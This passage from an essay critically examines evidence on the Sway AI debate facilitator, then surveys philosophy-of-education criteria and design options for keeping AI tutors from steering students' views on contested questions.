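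That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because a student at the end of a scale can change her answer only by moving inward. People also answer the same question slightly differently from one day to the next, so some who mark "strongly agree" the first time will mark "agree" the second time without having reconsidered anything.

A hypothetical class shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 700 students have fixed views on a seven-point scale, with 100 at each point. They answer twice, with no discussion in between. Each time, half mark their exact position and the rest miss by one point, equally often in each direction. Anyone whose answer would fall beyond the scale marks the nearest endpoint.

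| | At either end of the scale | Somewhere in between |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 200 students | 500 students |
| Moved to the other column | 75 (37.5%) | 75 (15%) |
| Second answer | 200 students | 500 students |

More than a third of the "extreme" students appeared to moderate, and they were two and a half times as likely to moderate as the others were to harden, even though nobody had changed their mind. The ratio arises because the same number of students appeared to move in each direction, but far fewer started at the extremes.

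The 23% fall is better evidence than the 56%, because in this example the total at the ends doesn't fall. But the 23% could still be too high. Sway uses students' first answers to pair those who disagree, so students who happened to answer strongly may be more likely to be included in the figures. In the most extreme case, where the data included only the 200 students who first marked an end, the number at the ends would fall to 125 with no change in anyone's views. Some students may also feel that marking "strongly agree" is rude after half an hour with a courteous opponent.

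Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* reports that students' opinions move about 1.5 points closer together on a seven-point scale. This figure has the same problem. In the invented class, two students who first answered 1 and 7 would end up almost 0.9 points closer, on average, just by answering again. The real amount of noise is unknown and could be much smaller.

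The change is probably not all noise. About 45% of students say they changed their minds about something related to the topic, and a student is unlikely to say that just because she ticked a different box. But she could say it after dropping one bad argument while keeping the same position on gun laws.

### What the partner does and what Guide does

Neither of Heterodox Academy's summaries mentions a control group. Without one, nobody can say how much students' answers would have changed if they had just answered again half an hour later, or chatted in pairs without Guide.

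The summaries also don't report whether opinions moved toward one side on average. A Guide that consistently moved only one side toward the other could produce the same convergence that Heterodox Academy reports.

To check for this across 1,630 topics, researchers would have to sort the statements by political direction. Agreeing that a country should tighten its gun laws and agreeing that it should relax them are opposite positions, so averaging everyone's agreement would be meaningless. Researchers would also have to look at the topics separately, since a shift to the left on one could cancel out a shift to the right on another.

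The summaries cite no journal article for the opinion figures. AVDF, the foundation that gave Heterodox Academy $341,647 to expand and study Sway, describes a large planned study in its announcement *Faculty Use AI to Strengthen Civil Discourse in Higher Education* (2026). The listed outcomes are students' openness to opposing views, their understanding of competing arguments and their confidence in handling disagreement. The direction of opinion change isn't listed, although Sway already collects the opinions needed to measure it.

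A conference paper from August 2026, *Now I Want to Listen More*, describes how its first author used Sway in two large lecture classes and a small seminar on gender. According to the abstract, Sway and other activities that promote dialogue fostered curiosity, critical thinking and epistemic humility. A teacher's account like this can show that the tool is practical to use in class, but not how much of the benefit came from the AI.

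Much of the softening in students' views may have come from the other student. A classmate has a sincere opinion, personal experience and reasons Guide might never raise, such as living on a farm far from any police station. Many students told Heterodox Academy that they had never before spoken with someone who disagreed so strongly, or so constructively. Half an hour with such a person might soften some views even without Guide.

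The more polite rewordings probably explain very little of the change. Sway flagged fewer than 1,000 of about 250,000 messages (under 0.4%), so most students would never have seen a rewording. Students may write more carefully because they know about the filter, but that would be hard to measure. Rewording can also change what a writer means, as it did with the edited posts on gun control, but this would affect few conversations.

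Guide's effect is much harder to guess, because it joins every chat and can introduce both questions and facts. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning students to three groups: one that answers the survey twice without chatting, one that chats in pairs without Guide, and one that chats in pairs with Guide present. Comparing the first two groups would show the partner's effect, and comparing the last two would show Guide's. Cullen and DiBella say their earlier studies of Democrats and Republicans gave "strong initial evidence" that AI-guided discussion helps people connect across divides, but they don't report such a comparison in their post.

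A human partner may also limit the harm a biased facilitator can do. If Guide asked why the neighbouring country's law saved so many lives, a partner who opposes such laws would have good reason to challenge the premise. A student alone with an AI tutor would have to notice the premise herself. Good results from Sway would therefore be only weak evidence that a one-to-one tutor is safe. The protection is weaker on Sway when two students agree and one plays devil's advocate, because neither believes the case Guide is helping to make.

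### Looking fair and having balanced effects

In a survey of more than 3,500 students, 87% agreed that Guide treated both sides with equal respect, and 3% disagreed. Heterodox Academy also reports that over 600 politically diverse Americans read real Sway transcripts and saw no directional bias, though they did detect bias when researchers had planted it. The summary cites no journal article for this study either.

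The planted bias makes this a much better test than a satisfaction survey because it shows that readers would have noticed at least some kinds of slant. The result is stronger evidence if the planted bias was subtle, but the summary doesn't include how obvious it was. Readers who notice when a Guide praises one side might still miss it when a Guide asks that side slightly easier questions.

The average could also hide disagreement, because the ratings would cancel out if liberal readers thought Guide leaned right and conservative readers thought it leaned left. The 3% of 3,500 students is about 105 people, and it would matter if nearly all of them held the same political views. On the podcast, Cullen described a stricter standard, in which an expert from each side reads the transcript and both agree that Guide wasn't favouring the other side.

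Even this standard applies only to what Guide says, not to how its words affect students. If Guide politely asked supporters of stricter gun laws harder questions than it asked opponents, both students in a chat might still say that Guide respected them, and a reader might well agree. But over many chats, supporters would drift toward the other side.

Researchers therefore need to measure opinion changes as well as ratings, though a shift mostly toward one side wouldn't by itself prove that Guide was unfair. In the voice experiment on feminism, researchers also couldn't tell from people's ratings which version of the chatbot had changed their opinions most.

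Guide's reputation for fairness could make a subtle bias more effective. Cullen told Teaching in Higher Ed that people seem happy to defer to Guide when it corrects a fact or points out an assumption, and never suspect it of having an agenda. That trust is useful when the correction is right, but if Guide corrected one side's errors more often than the other's, it would also help Guide steer people's conclusions.

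### The critics and the developers' replies

Several readers objected in the comments under Cullen and DiBella's post. One, Patrick Lin, worried that some disputes have no reasonable common ground, so looking for a compromise could be a mistake. DiBella replied that Sway aims at better reasoning and mutual understanding, and that consensus is "not at all our aim". Cullen added that instructors choose the topics, so a person decides what is open for debate. On the podcast he said he doesn't care whether a student ends up pro-choice or pro-life, as long as she holds her view more rationally.

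These are good replies about what Sway is for, but it is now advertised with figures that treat moderation as a success. Carnegie Mellon University also describes reducing polarization as one of Sway's aims. The topics in Cullen and DiBella's studies included the claim that the 2020 American election was stolen. Someone who goes from firmly rejecting that claim to being unsure has become more moderate and less accurate. *How to depolarize your students* argues that colleges should build common ground through a shared search for evidence and needn't look for a middle ground.

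The quiz fits Cullen's stated aim better than the opinion scale does, because a student can understand her opponent's reasons without changing her own opinion. Heterodox Academy's summaries don't include average quiz scores, and a high score after one chat wouldn't show that the student had learned to understand the next person she disagreed with.

Another criticism is that any facilitator has its makers' values built in. Bonni Stachowiak, the podcast's host, doubted that neutrality exists, and DiBella granted that perfect neutrality may not be a coherent idea. Cullen told the Chronicle of Higher Education that Sway's design is partly subjective and that other scholars would probably have built a different tool, according to excerpts in Bowdoin's *Dialogue Resources for Faculty*. He added that the AI at least applies its makers' principles consistently. This protects students from a human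 moderator's changing moods, but Sway would also repeat any mistake in those principles at more than 100 institutions.

A commenter, Nick, asked whether text chat teaches the right skill, since it removes much of what makes disagreement hard in person. He added that students' own reports of improvement can't settle this. Cullen replied that so much work now happens by message that getting better at text alone would be worthwhile, and DiBella noted that some disabled people can take part only online. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the skill transfers to face-to-face conversation. Cullen said that they expect it to and plan to test it. One instructor has used Sway chats to prepare students for discussion in person.

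Noah Gordon raised a different objection, that philosophers have plenty of training in argument yet rarely discuss the Israel-Palestine conflict in their departments. Cullen answered that people stay quiet because they fear for their grades, friendships or careers, not because they argue badly. That is a good reason to keep the chats private, but Gordon replied that it also suggests a more modest purpose for Sway. If fear keeps students silent, practicing in private may not make them speak up elsewhere.

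Nick's strongest complaint was that teachers, rather than an AI, should lead these discussions, and he accused Cullen and DiBella of celebrating the loss of 15 hypothetical teaching assistants. Cullen replied that wages for assistants and graders had come to around $40,000 the last time he taught the course, and that few universities would pay this. He wrote that most lecturers must choose between a small class and a large one without regular guided discussion. He also thinks Guide often moderates better than he could.

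The cost argument is persuasive, but a cheaper option than either assistants or Guide is for a lecturer to match students who disagree and let them chat by themselves. That might go badly on some topics, and students say Guide makes it feel safer to disagree. Only a trial with unguided pairs could show how much worse the unguided chats would be.

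## Which conclusions should a tutor be willing to teach?

Lecturers who use Sway decide for themselves what is open for debate. An AI tutor working alone with a student has to make such decisions throughout a lesson, because a single paragraph on gun laws may contain a false statistic, a moral conviction and a disputed forecast. The tutor would leave the false statistic standing if it corrected nothing, and would be teaching its own opinions if it also corrected the conviction and the forecast.

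Philosophers of education have long disagreed about which conclusions a teacher may teach as correct. Their theories are easiest to compare on three questions.

Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. One, published in 2019, followed more than 650,000 children born in Denmark and found no more autism among those who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Whether abortion should be legal depends largely on values, such as the moral status of a fetus and a woman's right to control her own body. Whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment is a question of fact, but economists disagree about it. In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger found no loss of fast-food jobs after New Jersey raised its minimum wage by about a fifth. In 2021 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that roughly doubling the national minimum, to $15 an hour, would eliminate 1.4 million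 jobs.

### A chair who gives no view

In 1967 two British bodies, the Nuffield Foundation and the Schools Council, commissioned Lawrence Stenhouse to develop a humanities course for pupils aged 14 to 16. In his Humanities Curriculum Project, pupils discussed issues such as abortion, divorce and war, using evidence that ranged from literature to journalism. The teacher chaired the discussion without giving an opinion. According to MacDonald's *Safari Profiles* (1975), 36 schools took part in trials between 1968 and 1970.

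Rudduck (1988), in *Changing the World of the Classroom by Understanding It*, explains that Stenhouse thought a teacher's authority might give her views undue weight. Neutrality was a procedure for the discussion, so the teacher could still have strong opinions. She also had to question pupils courteously and hold them to a high standard in interpreting the evidence. Stenhouse opposed deciding in advance what pupils should end up thinking because he thought it limited genuine inquiry.

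This approach suits abortion well. Stenhouse's team defined a controversial issue as one that divides students, parents and teachers because it involves a value judgement that evidence can't settle. The vaccine question doesn't fit that definition, however much people argue about it. The minimum wage fits awkwardly, because better evidence might settle it. A neutral chair could still give pupils the New Jersey study and the budget office's estimate, and ask why they differ.

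An AI tutor could easily copy the chair's silence, but Stenhouse's method also relied on the collected evidence, which his team chose beforehand and teachers could read. A language model usually chooses its points during the lesson, when no teacher is there to check them.

### Teaching what the reasons decide

In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, the philosopher Michael Hand (2020) thinks teachers should sometimes aim for a particular conclusion. He says they should persuade pupils to accept a moral standard, such as keeping promises, when the reasons for it are decisive, and to reject one, such as a ban on homosexual acts, when the reasons against it are decisive. When the arguments are inconclusive, as he thinks they are on eating meat, teachers should explain both sides and leave pupils to decide.

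Hand calls teaching "directive" when the teacher aims to persuade. The teacher needn't announce the answer. A maths teacher, for example, can guide pupils through a problem until they solve it themselves. Hand distinguishes this from indoctrination, which gives people beliefs on some basis other than evidence and argument. So directive teaching in his sense needn't be steering, provided the learner actually judges the reasons.

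By Hand's criterion, a tutor should try to help a student see that vaccines don't cause autism. It might ask her how researchers could find out, then show her what they found. Presenting the question as open would mislead her, and Hand describes treating settled moral standards as open as "tantamount to deception". The tutor should leave the morality of abortion open if neither side's reasons are decisive. It should also leave open whether a modest rise in the minimum wage reduces employment, though it could teach that a minimum of $500 an hour would reduce it.

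Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, accepts much of this but rejects two of Hand's arguments for it. Hand argues that pupils will stop caring about evidence if teachers don't endorse what it supports. Tillson agrees with two other critics, Warnick and Smith, that pupils may instead conclude that the teacher wants them to work out the answer themselves. Hand also argues that a teacher can persuade pupils of an unsettled claim only by non-rational means. But someone can have good reasons for a belief even if other people can reasonably reject it. For example, a student who concludes from the budget office's report that a $15 minimum wage would cost jobs hasn't been indoctrinated.

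Tillson defends Hand's criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, those that could do serious harm if people got them wrong. His example is that smoking greatly raises the risk of cancer, which a doctor would be wrong to keep from a smoker. The vaccine question is similar, because a student who gets it wrong may one day leave a child unprotected against measles.

Tillson also wants teachers to rely on agreement among experts, since neither they nor their pupils can assess all the evidence themselves. This is sensible advice for an AI tutor teaching about vaccines, but it helps less with abortion, because it's unclear who the experts would be. Even if most moral philosophers came to agree, many people would reasonably deny that this settled what the law should be.

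In *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, Sowey and Lockrobin agree that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating anyone, but argue that the risk remains. A learner may accept a sound argument only because her teacher obviously wants her to. An AI tutor could have the same effect if it kept questioning her until she gave the expected answer.

### When disagreement makes a question open

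A simpler criterion is that a question is open whenever many people disagree about it. The vaccine question would then be open, and a tutor would have to give any false belief equal treatment if enough people came to hold it. Hand objects that this criterion teaches pupils that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief".

Counting only reasonable people helps, but then someone has to define "reasonable". If it means following the evidence, the criterion is close to Hand's. Some political philosophers instead mean citizens who are willing to live with others on fair terms, and such citizens can still be badly wrong about vaccines. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that limiting schools to what these citizens can accept either has absurd consequences or undermines itself.

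Public values are another way to settle moral questions. The political theorist Amy Gutmann argues that democratic schools may teach the principles a democracy needs, such as political equality and religious toleration. A tutor could therefore teach that people of every race should have the vote, although no experiment proves it. Public values can't settle whether vaccines cause autism or whether higher wages reduce employment, so those questions need evidence. They don't clearly settle abortion either, because both sides appeal to them.

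Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy add a political test. They treat a policy question as open when it is being contested in places such as legislatures, courts and elections. For factual questions they look to the evidence, so a history teacher may correct a student who denies the Holocaust. Abortion is open in the United States by the political test, but it might not be in a country where nobody is trying to change the law, even though the moral arguments are the same. The test makes some sense for a school preparing future voters, but it is awkward for a tutor used in both countries.

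| What makes a question open | Vaccines and autism | Legal abortion | Minimum wage and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value judgement that evidence can't settle (Stenhouse) | Settled | Open | Unclear |
| No decisive reasons (Hand) | Settled | Open, if neither side's reasons are decisive | Open for modest rises |
| Many people disagree | Open | Open | Open |
| Public values don't settle it | Needs evidence instead | Probably open | Needs evidence instead |
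| Live in politics, for policy questions (Hess and McAvoy) | Settled by evidence | Open where the law is in dispute | Open while the evidence is |

The criteria mostly agree on these cases, but they conflict on others. Many people still think homosexual acts are wrong, so a tutor that decided by counting opinions would leave open a question that Hand considers settled. Hand lists a duty to vote as controversial, yet many of the teachers Hess and McAvoy studied openly urged students to vote.

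### Mistakes about what is settled

A tutor with a good criterion can still apply it badly. *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* (McAvoy, 2017) describes an invented economics teacher who tells her class in 2016 that every indicator shows the economy has improved under President Obama, and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they're talking about. She thinks she is stating a fact, but unemployment had fallen while income inequality had grown, so whether the economy had improved depended on what "improved" meant. Hess and McAvoy call such remarks "political seepage", and McAvoy cites research in which teachers who made them typically didn't remember doing so.

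A tutor could make the same mistake by saying in passing that minimum wage rises don't cost jobs, or without stating anything at all. Tillson uses the term "micro-directivity" for small signs of approval, such as saying "that's right" to one student or challenging one comment and letting another pass. A tutor that asked for evidence only when a student predicted job losses would be treating the question as settled, regardless of its instructions.

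The opposite mistake is to treat a settled question as open. Tillson warns that merely asking whether vaccines cause autism can suggest a doubt that experts no longer have. If a student already believes that vaccines cause autism, the tutor should discuss it with her, but it shouldn't choose the topic as an exercise in balanced debate.

A language model may be especially prone to this mistake, because its training text can contain furious arguments about settled questions. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as described on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disputes among experts from disputes between experts and much of the public. The dispute over whether vaccines cause autism is of the second kind, and the amount of argument online is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

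Many questions also mix facts and values. *Political impartiality in schools*, the British government's guidance for schools in England, allows teachers to explain partisan views but not to promote them. In its climate change example, quoted by Tax Research UK (2022), a blog critical of the guidance, teachers needn't balance the science with claims that humans aren't changing the climate, but they should treat proposed solutions in a balanced way. A tutor could separate facts from values in the minimum wage question too. How many jobs a rise would eliminate is a matter for evidence, while whether higher pay is worth losing those jobs is partly a matter of values.

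### Who should decide?

The instructor knows the class and the purpose of the lesson, and can change her mind when a student makes a good point, but McAvoy's economics teacher is also an instructor. Some critics say it is too much to expect teachers to sort settled moral questions from open ones. Hand rejects this objection in *Directing moral inquiry* (2020), though a teacher with thirty students and a new topic each week may sympathize with it.

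A school could make the decisions more consistent and explain them to parents, but it may have to follow the politics of its government. Since 2021, some American states have restricted teaching about race, gender or sexual orientation (Woo, Diliberti and colleagues, *Instruction About Social and Political Topics in K–12 Public Schools*).

Official sources aren't always reliable either. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim. A tutor that followed the agency would have started treating a settled question as open, despite the large studies that had found no link.

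The developer can consult specialists in every subject, but its mistakes will reach every school that uses the tutor. If nobody else decides how to classify a question, the model does so during the conversation, and it may classify the same question differently for two students.

A sensible division of responsibility would have the developer follow the research on factual questions and instructors choose which moral and policy questions to discuss. Because either the developer or the instructors could be wrong, the tutor should tell students when it is treating a claim as settled and why, so that they or their teachers can object.

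### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray's proposal relies on people's judgements of the answer instead of the reasons for each side. He suggests that a model asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that equal shares of people on both sides would say fairly includes their view, with those shares as large as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval.

Suppose a tutor could give any of four answers about gun laws.

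| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 68% | 66% |
| C | 55% | 55% |
| D | 45% | 78% |

Answer C has equal approval from both groups, but both prefer B, so C is excluded. For A, B and D, no other answer has higher approval from both groups. These three form the Pareto frontier, where one group's approval can rise only if the other's falls. The rule selects B because it has the smallest gap of the three, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' approval.

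In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason for this rule. They think society benefits from having some AI models that people on all sides trust, and a mediator stays neutral to earn that kind of trust. They also appeal to John Rawls's idea that fair rules are ones people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Someone who didn't know which side she would be on would have reason to want an answer that treated both equally.

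They tested the idea with 7,434 Americans, who rated replies on 20 issues, including abortion and a $15 minimum wage. On a scale from 0 to 1, replies that argued for one side averaged about 0.75 from people on that side and less than 0.5 from their opponents. Replies with a paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 from conservatives and 0.69 from liberals. The two-sided replies came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues.

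People approved of a balanced reply almost as much as one that took their side. The gap was larger on abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced reply. The researchers attribute this to some people objecting to any mention of the other side.

#### Approval and false balance

One objection to this rule is that people can approve of something false. Suppose an accurate reply about vaccines and autism gets approval from 90% of people who trust vaccines and 20% of those who don't. A vaguer reply, which says that scientists are still divided, gets 60% and 55%. Neither reply has higher approval in both groups, so the rule selects the vaguer one because the gap between the groups is smaller. That reply creates false balance by presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equally credible.

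Stray and colleagues designed their test for questions of value, so vaccines fall outside it. They also expect the test to push models toward accuracy, because people object to misleading arguments from the other side and a misleading answer should therefore lose approval. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this. This would probably work best when people can recognize a misleading claim, but a student new to a topic often can't.

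Complaints about false balance aren't proof of it either. One participant disliked a balanced reply on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". Vouchers help parents pay for private schools, and whether the state should fund them is the kind of policy question on which a tutor should present both sides.

The rule also doesn't determine which positions the answer should include. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that guarantees representation to any sufficiently united group above a certain size. A group would need a quarter of the population if the developer chose to represent four positions, but only a tenth if the developer chose ten. A developer could therefore bring vaccine sceptics into the answer by raising the number of positions, even if the evidence hadn't changed.

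Maximum equal approval is best used after someone has decided that a question is contested. It could then help a tutor describe the abortion debate in a way both sides recognize. It is less suitable as the goal of a whole lesson in argument, because a good objection to a student's essay may lower her approval of the tutor. The participants rated single replies, so the results don't show how a conversation would affect their opinions.

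### What a learner's independence requires

Many of these arguments assume that education should help people think for themselves. McAvoy describes this autonomy as the ability and willingness to weigh evidence, revise one's values and make reasoned decisions. A teacher violates students' autonomy by imposing a view without letting them examine the evidence.

For a tutor, this rules out flattery, threats and hiding good objections. It also rules out marking an essay down for opposing or supporting abortion. A tutor may correct the claim that vaccines cause autism, because a student can't make a reasoned decision about vaccination with false information. The tutor may also give her a strong argument against her own position, provided she can question the argument and see a fair reply.

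It is less clear whether a tutor must withhold its own view to protect learners' independence. In Persuasion's *Educators Should Practice Principled Neutrality*, the head of a school argues that his public statements could discourage students from finding their own views. About half of the 35 teachers in Hess and McAvoy's study also worried that sharing a view would influence students.

Students seemed less concerned. Of the 518 who answered the survey, 79% said it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions, though students who liked this objected to teachers who pushed or preached. Students also can't always tell when a teacher is sharing her views. Hess and McAvoy often found that students in the same class disagreed about whether she was.

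McAvoy's example of a lesson on gun laws shows how a teacher can withhold his opinion and still guide the discussion. After the class has studied the issue for two weeks, a student asks the teacher, Mr. Ford, whether Congress should bring back a ban on assault rifles. He opposes the ban, but instead of saying so, he asks someone from each side to give the best argument for the view they disagree with. Students this well prepared may be unlikely to just adopt his opinion, but withholding it keeps them talking to each other.

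A teacher who keeps her opinion to herself does much less for students' independence if that opinion still steers the discussion. EdCan Network, citing a 1986 argument by Kelly, distinguishes neutrality, which is about the teacher's personal stance, from impartiality, which is about how she teaches. An AI tutor that asks harder questions of one side doesn't respect students' independence by withholding its own view. It would respect their independence more if it openly took a position but examined both sides equally.

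### The case for open disclosure

Warnick and Smith propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher says which position she finds most reasonable, gives her reasons and invites students to consider why she might be wrong. In a lesson on abortion, a tutor could state a position, acknowledge the strongest objection to it and ask the student to attack the tutor's reasoning.

The best argument for a tutor stating its own view is that the student can then examine it. Any leaning the tutor has may affect which points it raises, and a student who knows about the leaning can look for what is missing. The tutor also gives her an argument to practise on and can show her how to hold a position while taking objections seriously. And if she sincerely asks what the tutor thinks, an honest reply treats her as someone who can cope with disagreement.

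This argument is stronger for human teachers than for an AI tutor. A teacher has a reasonably stable opinion and can explain how she came to it. A model may give different opinions in different conversations, and in Tsirtsis's experiments the opinions that models expressed only moderately predicted the direction of their edits. A student who heard that her tutor favoured legal abortion might watch for bias in that direction and miss bias in the other. Even knowing about a bias may not be enough to protect a student from it, since people in the budget experiment who noticed their chatbot's bias seemed to be influenced about as much as everyone else.

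The number of classrooms a tutor reaches also matters. McAvoy considers a teacher who wears a Hillary Clinton badge to school during the 2016 election. If other teachers wear different badges, hers is one opinion among many, but if every teacher wears the same one, the school itself seems to have taken a side. A tutor that gave the same verdict on abortion in thousands of classrooms would be closer to the second case.

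A tutor should therefore usually keep its verdict on contested questions to itself, but say that it is doing so and that it may still have leanings. A teacher who wants the benefits of disclosure could assign the tutor a position and tell the class so. Students would then have a view to argue against without mistaking it for the tutor's own judgement. On whether vaccines cause autism, the tutor should say plainly what the evidence shows, and still give a serious answer to the reasons of a student who disagrees.

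## Which designs reduce steering, and how can a tutor be tested for it?

A tutor that doesn't state a view on gun laws can still steer students by the points it raises and the drafts it praises. Developers and teachers can limit this in several ways, but few studies have measured whether these methods keep tutors from swaying learners' opinions.

| Design | What the closest studies measured |
|---|---|
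| An instruction to be neutral | Mostly how slanted the answers looked to readers |
| Learners commit to a view before getting help | Accuracy and trust in AI |
| Feedback on structure only | How well models judge logic and quality |
| Equal questioning of both sides | Changes of opinion, but with no group that had no chatbot |
| An announced opposing role | Changes of opinion, with the same gap |
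| Several assistants | Quality of writing and similarity of ideas |
| Sources chosen by the instructor | How the model's own answers changed |
| Human partners | Opinions before and after, without a control group |

### Telling the tutor to be neutral

The simplest design is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the tutor to be neutral. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested such an instruction on 24 models and 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements of the answers. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. When the researchers asked the models to be neutral, people, especially Republicans, saw less slant.

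Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, gives the death penalty as an example. An Alibaba model's answer favored abolition and left out victims' families and deterrence. The answer from a Google model with the neutral instruction included strong arguments for both sides and noted that American states remain divided.

A student would probably learn more from the second answer, but the study measured readers' impressions of the answers, not what readers believed afterward. In Aldahoul's experiment, neither the balanced model nor the ordinary ones detectably changed opinions, so the experiment can't show that the instruction helped.

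Neutrality also has a drawback in a lesson on argument. The neutral answers used words such as "complex" and "careful" more often, and a tutor that calls every point complex gives a student little to argue with. A model can also be neutral on questions that are already settled. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini would not say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Google fixed that answer, but an instruction to be neutral still helps only if the tutor can recognize which questions are settled.

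A developer can also train the model itself. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a method in which a second model places each reply on a scale between a left-wing and a right-wing reply to the same request. The method also scores helpfulness, so the model can't score well by avoiding a position. But a reply must reach its own conclusion to get a high helpfulness score. A teacher would usually want the tutor to leave the conclusion to the student on a topic like gun laws, so a tutor would need a different scoring rule.

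### Limiting what the tutor sees and says

Students who commit to a claim and reasons before getting help can compare the tutor's points with their own, but this also reveals their views to the tutor. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults ranked items in imaginary survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then ranked the items again. The model recommended about one more wrong item for every four additional wrong items people had chosen at first. People and the model may have independently misjudged some of the same items, but people also finished with worse rankings when the model repeated more of their mistakes.

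The software could avoid this by saving the student's claim for her teacher and hiding it from the tutor until the tutor has written questions for both sides. This suggestion would need testing.

A tutor that comments only on structure has less need to introduce its own facts. It might tell the gun-law student that her second reason has no evidence, or that she hasn't answered an objection. But deciding whether a reason has enough evidence is a judgement of quality, and in Zahraei's experiments, models judged quality partly by whether they agreed. Limiting the tutor to checking whether each part is present would give its own views less influence. A tutor that comments only on structure would also have to ignore the student's false claim that gun deaths rose last year, so her teacher would need to check the facts.

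Equal questioning deals more directly with a tutor that finds objections to one side more easily. The program could require the tutor to raise one objection to leaving gun laws alone for every objection to tightening them, whatever the student thinks. The objections should also be about equally strong, so the developer could have people from each side write them in advance. The lesson would take longer, and the student would spend half of it on objections to a view she doesn't hold. On a settled question, the tutor would have to drop the rule to avoid false balance.

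A teacher can announce an opposing role by telling the class that the tutor will argue against whatever each student writes, so students know why they are hearing one side. The role can still steer students. Song's students changed their positions more often with the opposing chatbot than with the balanced one. The announcement might reduce this effect, but researchers would have to compare the same opponent with and without it to find out. The tutor also has to be an equally good opponent for everyone, which GPT-4o was not when it argued about feminism.

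Using several assistants would help most if their leanings cancelled out. That seems unlikely, because Americans see nearly all models as leaning the same way. In one experiment, two assistants seemed to preserve more variety than a single assistant, but the experiment did not measure opinions.

A teacher could instead restrict the tutor to a folder of sources that she has read, much as Stenhouse's team chose the evidence for pupils. This takes time, and her choice of sources may itself steer students. Models tend to move toward whatever arguments they receive, so a folder with seven articles for tighter gun laws and three against could bias the tutor as well as the class.

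A human partner can supply challenges that the tutor leaves out. Sway, which uses such partners, has collected more data on opinions than any of the other designs, but without a control group the data can't show how much the partner contributed. The partners also have to disagree, and in a class where 27 of 30 students support tighter gun laws, at most three pairs can include a real opponent.

Most of these designs can work together. A tutor could draw an equal number of objections to each position from the teacher's folder before it sees the student's claim, and then pass the student on to a classmate.

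### What companies tell their models to do

Many tutors run on a general model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the company's rules apply unless the tutor's developer changes them. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec sets balanced answers as the default. If a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the model may reply that it has no opinion and offer to present several views. The model should still give a plain answer where no valid opposing view exists.

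A user can also ask for one side's case. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," and the model should argue for taxes. This works well for a tutor that has told the learner it is playing an opponent. But OpenAI also lets developers assign the model a viewpoint, and acknowledges that users may not know about it. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover tutors that other companies build on its models, so a school should ask to see the system prompt.

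Anthropic has similar rules for its Claude models. They should generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and give the best case for most viewpoints on request. Developers can change these defaults. Anthropic's rough test for manipulation is whether the person would be upset to learn how the model was trying to influence them. This could catch deliberate flattery, but it would probably miss a habit of asking one side harder questions, because the habit is unintentional.

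Some of Anthropic's training is poorly suited to a tutor of argument. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that Anthropic has trained its models to have, including the belief that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives" on topics that might involve biases. Much of a tutor's job in teaching argument is to push students to do exactly that. Anthropic revises these traits regularly, but a developer who builds such a tutor on Claude may have to write instructions that work against the model's training.

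The chatbots' study modes add rules about teaching. OpenAI wrote the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode with teachers, scientists and experts on pedagogy. None of the aims that Willison quotes from OpenAI's announcement concerns contested questions. They include encouraging active participation, managing cognitive load and giving supportive feedback. Anthropic had introduced Learning Mode, which is also Socratic, for Claude a few months earlier, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer*. Google added a similar mode, Guided Learning, to Gemini in August 2025.

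When a student uses ChatGPT's study mode to discuss gun laws, how balanced the discussion is probably depends on OpenAI's general rules and how the model tends to respond. When OpenAI launched study mode, it planned to train the teaching behaviour into its main models later. That might make the tutor more consistent, but outsiders would have fewer instructions to read and more reason to test what the tutor does.

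### Warning and training learners

Warnings did not protect people from biased autocomplete, but a more pointed warning has worked in conversations with ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to talk each person out of the belief over three rounds of messages.

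Before the conversation, one group saw no warning and another read that AI systems in general can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it against their party's views. The last group also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photo of him with a politician from the other party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general warning made no detectable difference. The warning about the person's own party reduced the fall to 0.93 points (23% less persuasion), and the version about Altman reduced it to 0.86 (28% less). People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, as a teacher of argument might hope, but didn't dismiss the chatbot more often.

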